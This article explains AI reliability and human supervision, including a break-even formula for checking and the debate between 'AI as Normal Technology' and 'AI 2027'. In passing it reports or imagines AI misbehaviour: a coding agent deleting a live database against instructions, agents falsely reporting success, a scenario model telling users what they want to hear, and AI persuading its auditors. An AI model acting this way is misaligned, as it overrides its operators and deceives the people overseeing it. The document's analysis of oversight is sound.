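# AI Reliability and the Need for Human Supervision

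## Reliability, supervision and the cost of checking

Human supervision of AI is the work people do to approve, watch, audit or correct an AI system's output. Organisations pay for it because AI systems make mistakes. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how long it will be worth paying for. Much of the disagreement is about a few quantities that an organisation can at least try to measure: how often the system errs, how many of the errors a human checker finds, and how much an error and the checking each cost.

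An error rate alone is not enough to decide how much checking an AI system needs. In 2024 researchers ran more than 13,000 speech recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's freely available transcription model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or implied a false authority. One bad transcript in a hundred is acceptable in a searchable podcast archive but not in a hospital's patient records, where an invented allergy reads just like a real one and the next doctor may act on it.

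### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does a task, including how bad its failures are. The difference matters most for agents. Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that the term still lacks a standard definition. Here it means AI systems that work on a task through a series of actions, such as running code or issuing refunds.

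*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to split reliability into four parts, measured with twelve metrics. Consistency means that the same request gets the same result. An airline's agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies the identical request in the other two. Robustness means that the agent performs steadily when conditions change in ways that should not matter, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that the damage is limited when the agent fails.

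An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two agents might each complete 60% of their tasks. If one succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of a hundred every time, its operator can learn which 40 not to give it. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, its past failures don't help its operator predict which tasks it will fail next.

An average success rate also doesn't show how severe the errors are. Suppose system A errs on 2% of tasks and each error costs $10, while system B errs on only 1%, but one in a hundred of its errors costs $100,000 and the rest cost $10. System B's expected loss is about $10.10 per task against $0.20 for system A, roughly fifty times as much, and a trial of a few hundred tasks would probably not include a $100,000 error. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves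 safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well. One of their examples is the coding assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Errors can also cluster in one kind of work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six document tasks typical of regulated finance. One model got 92.7% of items right overall but only 31.9% in reconciliation, which meant checking whether a closing balance matched a log of transactions and, if not, finding the difference. It did about as well as a coin toss at telling whether the figures matched, and much worse at finding the difference.

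The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do and what people can trust it to do every time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the term in their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main example is the self-driving car, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of learning on real roads. Until a system is reliable enough to work alone, a human reviewer can check its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable without human supervision.

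### Forms of supervision

Engineers have long graded how much a machine does by itself. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use now. Most supervision of AI takes one of four forms.

The most intensive form of supervision is step approval, which requires a person to approve each action before it takes effect. Many sources call it "human in the loop" and equate it with oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it is only one model of oversight, and an extreme one, because it gives up so much of the benefit of automation that the human either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a milder version of the problem in *Trustworthy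 agents in practice*. When a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated requests for permission. Anthropic's coding agent therefore has a setting that lets the user review and approve the whole plan at the start and still step in at any point while the agent carries it out.

Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, though how much the person can do varies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-level scale. At the top level, the person is an "observer" who can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

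In an audit, someone periodically checks a sample of finished work, or tests the whole system before it goes into use and at intervals afterward. Audits can reveal that a system has become worse, but they don't catch faulty cases outside the sample.

A person on call does nothing until the system hands over a case. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) derives a rule for these handovers from a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. The software passes a decision to a human if the records contain too few similar situations, if past practice leaves the next step too uncertain, or if too much money is at stake. This kind of supervision depends on the rule selecting the right cases, because the person on call never sees an error in a case that looks routine.

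Feng and colleagues rank the observer as less involved than the "approver", whom the agent contacts when it fails or reaches a risky step. This order is only rough, because an observer who watches a screen all day spends more time supervising than an approver whom the agent rarely contacts.

A company that switches off its approval prompts may therefore still supervise the agent by monitoring it, auditing its work and keeping someone on call. An AI system is unsupervised only when people do none of these things and approve none of its steps. As users of Anthropic's coding agent gain experience, they similarly let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

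### The break-even error rate

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the system's error rate (*p*), the share of errors that the checker finds, or catch rate (*d*), the loss from an error that gets through (*L*), and the cost of checking one piece of work (*c*). This assumes that an error causes no loss once the checker has found it.

Without a check, the expected loss per task is *p* × *L*. With a check, the organisation pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the checker misses, so its expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The second figure is lower than the first when

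*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Solving for *p* gives the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than it saves:

break-even rate = *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a check costs $5, the checker finds 80% of errors, and a missed error costs $400. Checking breaks even when the system's error rate is 5 / (0.8 × 400), or 1.56%, which is one error in 64 tasks. If the system errs 2% of the time, each check prevents $6.40 of expected loss, so the organisation should keep checking. At 1%, each check prevents only $3.20, so it should stop. If a missed error costs $40,000 instead, the break-even rate drops to 0.0156%, or one error in 6,400 tasks. An error rate of 1% is then 64 times the break-even rate, and the organisation should check the system's work.

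If the checker in the $400 job finds only 40% of errors, the break-even error rate doubles to 3.1%, and the system with a 2% error rate is no longer worth checking. Poor checking can therefore make it cheaper to stop checking, even when the system has not become more reliable.

Manufacturers have used nearly the same rule for decades. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming advised them to inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeded a break-even rate, and otherwise to inspect none. That rate is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage later if the part is defective. (His version has no *d* because it assumes that inspection finds every defect.) SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of his examples. A television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 apiece, although only 0.015% were bad and each bad one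 cost $30 to fix. The break-even rate was 1%, so the tests were unnecessary and wasted $17.76 per set. A department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake downstream, which gives a break-even rate of 0.05%. Its error rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was worthwhile, whereas the television maker could have skipped testing at that rate.

Deming's rule holds only for a stable process, and the same condition applies to AI. Even "no inspection" meant enough inspection to know that the process had stayed stable, which amounts to an audit. A change of model, or of the work people give it, can break that condition much as a new supplier would. A process may also never reach the threshold. Papadakis, an engineer who reviewed manufacturing cases under Deming's rule in 1985, found several in which full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

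Checkers also decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up the error than the one before. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to unwind if it gets through. The first minute of checking is then worthwhile only if the system errs more than about 0.85% of the time. As long as the error rate stays above that threshold, improving the system shortens checking but doesn't change the share of drafts that go out with an error. If the system improves from 10% errors to 2%, for example, a checker who knows both figures cuts the time spent on each draft from about twelve minutes to about four, and about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, but it gives a reason not to treat a steady rate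 of final errors as proof that the AI has stopped improving.

Estimating each of the four numbers costs money. Lijo calculates that an organisation must check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that a system errs less than 0.85% of the time. In the example above, the same calculation gives 191 error-free cases for the $400 job and about 19,000 for the $40,000 job, which would cost roughly $96,000 to check at $5 each. Proving that checking can stop is therefore hardest for the jobs in which errors matter most. These figures also assume an auditor who misses nothing.

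The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinician's notes from a consultation. Under a strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. When they varied the standard on a sample of the notes, the share ranged from 28% to 97%. A buyer therefore can't use a vendor's error rate in the formula without knowing what the vendor counted as an error. A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant known errors in verified cases and count how many the checker finds. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adapts this method from the retraining of nuclear reactor operators.

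The cost of checking is perhaps the easiest of the four to change. In Ahuja's tests, reviewers had to check all of a tool's output when it gave no indication of its confidence, because they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they had to check only 49% of the output, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. Reviewers could now apply the break-even rule to each item, checking the doubtful half and leaving the rest, even though the tool had not become more accurate.

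### What the rule leaves out

The formula is applied to each task separately, and the average losses are added up. It leaves out chains of AI steps that are checked only at the end, and what a careful checker has to be paid. It also omits three other things that directly affect when an organisation will stop checking.

AI errors can affect many cases at once. A thousand separate mistakes spread over a year and a thousand identical mistakes on one morning have the same average cost per task if *L* stays fixed. It rarely does, because a company that could survive the scattered mistakes may go bankrupt when they all happen together. Copies of one model share their faults, and so may models trained on its output. Other speech recognisers, for example, have been trained on Whisper's transcripts. Adding AI checkers helps less when their errors coincide. In a simulation from *Selective Verification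 in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), a panel of AI workers decided by majority vote, and each worker was wrong 20% of the time. With independent errors, the majority was wrong in about 2% of cases. When a shared failure affected one case in ten and raised each worker's error rate in those cases to 80%, the majority was wrong in 11.6% of all cases, and even unanimous verdicts were wrong one time in ten. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking AI with AI produces false confidence because the systems share errors.

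Losses may also fall on outsiders. In a company's decision, *L* is only the part of the loss that the company bears. If an error does $40,000 of damage and the company bears only $400 of it, the company will stop checking once the error rate falls to 1.56%, even though the rate that makes sense for everyone affected is a hundredth of that. Catalini and colleagues argue that this makes unverified deployment rational for the individual firm. Liability can shift the loss back to the company that makes the decision. Pal and Bhattacharya recount that Air Canada was found liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

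Finally, the law makes some checks compulsory. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and to the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. Where the law requires a human check, the check continues, however low the error rate, until the law changes. But regulation has gaps. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. When Stanciuc reported the findings in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026), none of the 27 products in use was regulated as a medical device.

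### Transformative AI, strong AGI and the three views

The debate about supervision is partly about how far AI will advance, and two terms recur in it. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution or beyond. Because this definition concerns effects, many closely supervised systems could in principle meet it together. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that learns, adapts and works autonomously at least as well as top humans in virtually every task. This definition requires the system itself to be reliable, since a system that needs someone to check every result isn't working autonomously at the level of a top professional. Looser definitions of AGI are common. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one that requires a single system able to perform all economically valuable tasks, and they object that this standard keeps changing because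 automation changes which tasks are valuable.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be good business. Others expect sufficiently capable models to become reliable too, so that supervision ends in one job after another as error rates fall below the level at which it is worth its cost. Rabanser and colleagues' paper answers the claim that sufficiently capable models will become reliable. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of AI work to fall much faster than the cost of checking it, leading firms to drop supervision while errors are still frequent and costly enough to need it.

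## The view that errors will keep people supervising AI

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Their case for supervision depends on how organisations discover a system's errors and who bears the consequences, not on AI progress stalling. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

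### Learning from errors in use

Developers can't foresee every situation in which people will use a complex system, so some failures appear only after release. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This input predicted sepsis very well in old records but was useless on a ward, where the tool had to warn doctors before they acted. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to send it more than a few messages.

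A developer therefore has to put a system to work, see where it fails, fix it and then extend its use. The more harm a failure does, the more slowly the developer can repeat these steps. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn in only a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars are at the other extreme, and their developers needed decades. Most of the work that companies want to give to agents falls between these cases. A wrongly booked flight is far less serious than a crash, but a travel company still can't let an agent learn by booking thousands of wrong flights.

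Success in one setting also transfers poorly to others. Much of what workers know about how their organisation runs is unwritten, so developers have to repeat the loop in each sector and, for complex tasks, perhaps in each firm. Privacy concerns limit how much data firms will share. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that reliable applications will arrive sector by sector, and slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and they think safety is a major reason.

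The argument relies heavily on the claim that organisations must learn about AI failures separately. If a diagnostic tool has a fault that appears once in 100,000 cases, a hospital that uses the tool 50 times a day will encounter the fault about once every five and a half years. A vendor that collects failure reports from a thousand such hospitals will see it about every two days. The argument is therefore strongest where failures depend on local conditions or nobody pools the reports, and weaker for a product that one company sells everywhere and can correct everywhere at once.

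### Work as control

While developers are still learning where a system fails, someone has to catch its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing percentage of human jobs and tasks will involve controlling AI. They compare this to factories, where people once did most of the work by hand and now monitor assembly lines, program robots, run quality checks and respond to breakdowns. They also expect people's jobs to include more work specifying exactly what a system should do, which takes a lot of effort, as they note anyone who has outsourced a software project knows.

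In 2026, the two authors applied the prediction to programmers in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, which shares the essay's name. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the product and being accountable for it. AI has mainly sped up the building. The article cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. That fits the authors' account, although the release count doesn't separate the effect of human checking from that of code that added little. They expect the engineer to become something like a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine and spends most of the job keeping it under control. This work is already demanding, and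 Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, has described being mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising agents.

In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan gave a rule of thumb for where people are still needed. He argued that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running automatically. A general-purpose model that helps treat patients would therefore need a person to supervise it, while software built for one narrow medical task might not. Narayanan based the rule partly on tests by his Princeton group, in which reliability had improved much less than capability. He hopes reliability will keep improving and make automation easier, so he does not present the rule as permanent.

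### The market argument

Narayanan and Kapoor expect mainly market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". By the break-even formula, this requires human review to cost less than the losses it prevents. Suppose an insurer's agent settles 1,000 claims a day, gets 2% of them wrong and loses $400 on each mistake. Without checks, the errors cost $8,000 a day. A review team that costs $3,000 a day and catches 80% of the errors reduces the total cost to $4,600. A rival without a review team would be $3,400 a day worse off, even after saving on wages.

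There is some evidence from software development that careless use of AI does harm. In "vibe coding", a person tells an agent what to build and neither watches it work nor reviews the code. The AI as Normal Technology essay cites a dataset of developers' sessions with coding agents, in which vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers had volunteered their logs, so the figure may not hold for developers in general.

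Some commentators object that firms will find it too expensive to pay people to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that reports of badly supervised agents deleting databases are "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such carelessness is unusual. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because news coverage favours dramatic failures that somebody noticed. A company that stopped reading its agent's work and slowly lost money would not make the news. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised, high-stakes use one of the most critical gaps in what is known about AI.

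### Alternatives to step approval

Firms that check too much are also at a competitive disadvantage, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every step an AI takes will either lose out or turn into rubber-stamping. Competition therefore preserves only the forms of supervision that are worth their cost to the firm.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes audits and monitoring instead, along with measures from safety engineering and computer security. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new circuit breakers for stock trading. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that people can undo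 mistakes they find later.

A shop could combine these measures for an agent that issues refunds. The agent might have no access to card numbers, be limited to $200 per refund, and stop automatically after paying out $10,000 in an hour. Staff could reverse any refund within two days and audit 50 of them each week. Nobody would approve individual refunds, but a malfunctioning agent could pay out no more than $10,000 in an hour.

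Such measures mostly reduce the loss from an error, which is a problem for the prediction about jobs. In the previous section's example of a $5 check and a $400 loss per missed error, the break-even error rate was 1.56%. If a spending limit or an undo button cuts the loss to $40, the break-even rate rises to 15.6%. Good engineering controls can therefore make human checkers unnecessary in jobs where the AI still makes frequent errors. People would still have to design and maintain the controls, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as control work, but this might employ far fewer people than checking does.

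The alternatives to step approval also have limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society study of the use of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, examines audits after the event, real-time monitoring and "steering", which means setting an agent's task, permissions and constraints before it starts. It finds each practice necessary but limited. Because agents act quickly and across many systems, a small mistake can spread before anyone intervenes. The study finds that effective oversight requires people who know what the system can and can't do, and who can observe enough of its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. A firm that replaces step approval with monitoring still has to pay for that knowledge and attention.

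### When someone else pays for the errors

In the insurance example, the insurer bears the whole cost of its agent's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is often not so, and their main counterexample is social media. Critics blame the algorithms that choose what users see, which are a kind of AI, for many social ills, but it is hard to attribute a particular harm to a particular feed. TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, and market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenue with the public good. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to the product and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Among self-driving firms, they argue, the safer ones have also done better commercially.

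The same problem existed long before AI. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators once neglected safety to compete, because other people suffered the harm. A very large deployer is another exception, since it could do catastrophic damage before its losses put it out of business. The paper's hypothetical example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a vast scale. The paper excludes military AI from its analysis.

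For most of these cases, they propose regulation that makes companies bear the costs, through inspections, liability, labelling or certification. They also want the rules to recognise degrees of oversight. If the law distinguishes only between automated and non-automated decisions, a firm that audits and limits its system must meet the same requirements as one that does nothing, so it has less reason to develop better controls.

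The forecast therefore depends on politics as well as markets, and much office work resembles social media more than transport. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system will rarely learn why, and the employer may never notice that it lost a good candidate. Such an employer may stop checking the system's decisions and face no consequences unless a regulator or court intervenes.

In the AI as Normal Technology essay on software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor write that even if the technical barriers to full automation disappear, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. That is a proposal about what people should do. As a forecast, the argument that errors will keep people supervising AI applies only while checking is worthwhile. After that, supervision would continue only where people had decided to require it.

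### Forecasting and persuasion

A human supervisor is useful only if they can add something to the AI's judgement. Proponents of this view concede that people no longer can in chess, where a player paired with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few real-world tasks are like chess. In most, they argue, speed matters little, and trained people with good tools already come close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random.

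"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) offers two predictions as tests of this claim. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially if they use simple automated tools. The second is that the same limit will apply to persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

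AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. On 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus, and bots held five of the top ten places. In September AI systems took the top two places, and AFP reported that no AI had won the contest before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company withdrew his judgement of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar results on a separate benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

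Winning a single contest can be partly luck, especially when many bots enter. Metaculus's comparison of teams is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot. But in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

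A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. But the prediction also implies that progress will level off near the human level, which the bots have only just reached. Staying level with the professionals for several more seasons would support the prediction, while a clear and lasting lead would count against it.

Commentators disagree about how much further forecasting can improve. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that further gains of ordinary size are possible. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting, because much of what people want to forecast is chaotic. It also disputes that forecasting is an important test of the normal-technology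 thesis.

In a later guide to their thesis, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the irreducible error is not a fixed number and that better AI can improve human forecasters too. This makes the prediction harder to test, because a team allowed to use the best bot can always match it by copying its forecast. The original wording limits the team to "simple automated tools", so that version of the prediction can fail. For supervision, a more useful experiment would compare the bots alone with the bots plus a human reviewer, to measure what the reviewer adds.

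The evidence on persuasion counts more heavily against them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text chats, and measured how far their partners' agreement moved on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. About eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI, didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, AI was roughly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

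None of this tests the exact prediction. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted charity experiments in 2025 because people often give voluntarily. But they had also named persuasion as a field in which people perform close to the limit, and these experts did not. The AI's advantage came largely from speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called irrelevant in most areas. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor had said it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience, but an employer has no reason to slow its AI to a human pace.

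The result matters for supervision because the authors had called control more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with misaligned goals could use persuasion on the people who audit it. They didn't test auditors, who can compare an agent's claims with its records and may be harder to sway than members of the public. An auditor who relies on the agent's own explanations loses much of that protection.

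## The view that supervision ends when AI becomes reliable enough

Other forecasters expect developers to improve AI's reliability along with its other abilities. The best-known account is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are unreliable and ask their users to confirm purchases. In early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Late that year, people who can manage and quality-control teams of AIs are very well paid, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But by June 2027 most of OpenBrain's own staff have nothing useful to contribute, and by December AI is much better than the best person at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for this to happen, though their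 median estimates were somewhat later.

### How AI would become reliable

Lifland explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). When the team began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", the ability to make steady progress on tasks with many steps. One of the biggest parts of this skill is noticing and correcting mistakes. Developers had done little training on long tasks, so Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude might be enough. In the scenario, OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and trains Agent-2 almost continuously on games, coding challenges and research problems.

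Self-correction can greatly raise an agent's success rate on long tasks. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its steps, a task has 100 steps, and a single uncorrected error ruins it. The agent would complete only 37% of its tasks. Repairing 90% of its errors would raise that to 90%, and repairing 99% would raise it to 99%. Lifland expects self-correction to help across many kinds of work. But an agent can repair only the errors it recognises. If it doesn't know that its employer never refunds gift cards, it won't notice a mistaken refund however many times it rereads its work.

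OpenBrain trains Agent-3 partly on its own corrections. The model thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other copies of itself, and often finds its first attempt was wrong. The company keeps the better results, trains the model to produce them directly, and repeats the process. Early versions of this method worked on problems with easily verified answers, such as mathematics and coding. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut work well enough to learn from it.

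That is a large assumption, and the scenario itself describes what happens where it fails. Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks because researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones there and train it accordingly. On more philosophical questions, it still tells users what they want to hear. If graders can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one, training rewards convincing errors, which are also the errors human checkers are most likely to miss. So even on this view, AI should become reliable last at the work that is hardest to check.

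The last part of the mechanism is automated AI research. Once AI has taken over OpenBrain's coding, the company uses it to build training environments for tasks the models still do badly, such as choosing promising research questions or coordinating large groups. In Ahuja's finance tests, one model did well overall but failed at reconciliation. Automated researchers could respond to such a weakness by generating thousands of practice ledgers with known answers.

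OpenAI is pursuing this kind of automation. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle whole projects by itself by 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for the second goal is now March 2028, and Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and they had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In *An Alien Mind*,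 Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

### Infinite time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Lifland expects time horizons to become infinite eventually. An AI that could beat the best person at virtually every task would do so at any task length, so its horizon would have no upper limit. For the horizon to become infinite, it has to double at an increasing pace.

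When this happens depends heavily on how quickly the doublings speed up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes only 1% less time, they need 400 months, or about 33 years. Lifland's model uses computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, instead of calendar time, but it is sensitive in the same way. He called the difficulty of estimating this rate of speedup one of the method's two biggest limitations. He based his own estimate partly on the intuition that moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

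An infinite time horizon wouldn't be enough to end supervision. At the usual threshold, it would mean only that AI completes at least half of the tasks of any length. The $400 job in the first section was worth checking until the error rate fell to 1.56%. Lifland also expects success rates to approach 100% at every length, and this is the part of his forecast that matters for supervision.

### Output and human attention

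Human checking limits how much AI can produce. Suppose a report takes a person eight hours to write and one hour to check. If AI writes the reports instantly and the person checks every one, they can release eight in an eight-hour day instead of one. Making the AI faster or cheaper doesn't raise that number. If the person checks only one report in 20, they can release 160 a day. If nobody has to check the reports, output depends on computing power and demand for reports.

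In the *AI 2027* scenario, people can supervise even less, because they need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain therefore has the weaker Agent-2 do much of the monitoring, and its researchers work in shifts around the clock to keep up with what the AIs have found.

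Yet those 200,000 copies only quadruple the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding yields less and less. OpenAI likewise expects the research tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. Outside the laboratory, institutions can be even slower to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Ending human checks would therefore remove one limit on growth, and the next limit would determine how much faster the economy grew.

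### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor together and wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared that November.

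They agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI automates a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another. AI will mostly be a tool that can't work by itself for long periods, and industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced it is reliable enough. The *AI 2027* authors added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if it reaches top human level in most jobs long before it does in nearly all of them.

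They also agreed that high test scores may not bring reliability. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but would probably still fail regularly at tasks that people find fairly simple. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book London by accident, whereas an AI agent might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. They attributed this unreliability mainly to the long tail of unusual errors. They expected AI to be useful where a person can reasonably check the work, but thought it might still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance.

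The flight example is a weaker claim than the general prediction that simple tasks will still trip AI up. The *AI 2027* team said only that they wouldn't be very surprised if there were no reliable flight-booking agent in 2028, so having one by then wouldn't contradict their statement. The example does show that they considered several more years of human checking plausible.

Both groups defined strong AGI as matching or exceeding top humans in reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their own view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

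*AI 2027* expected developers to fix the flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. They also expected people to do better than the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

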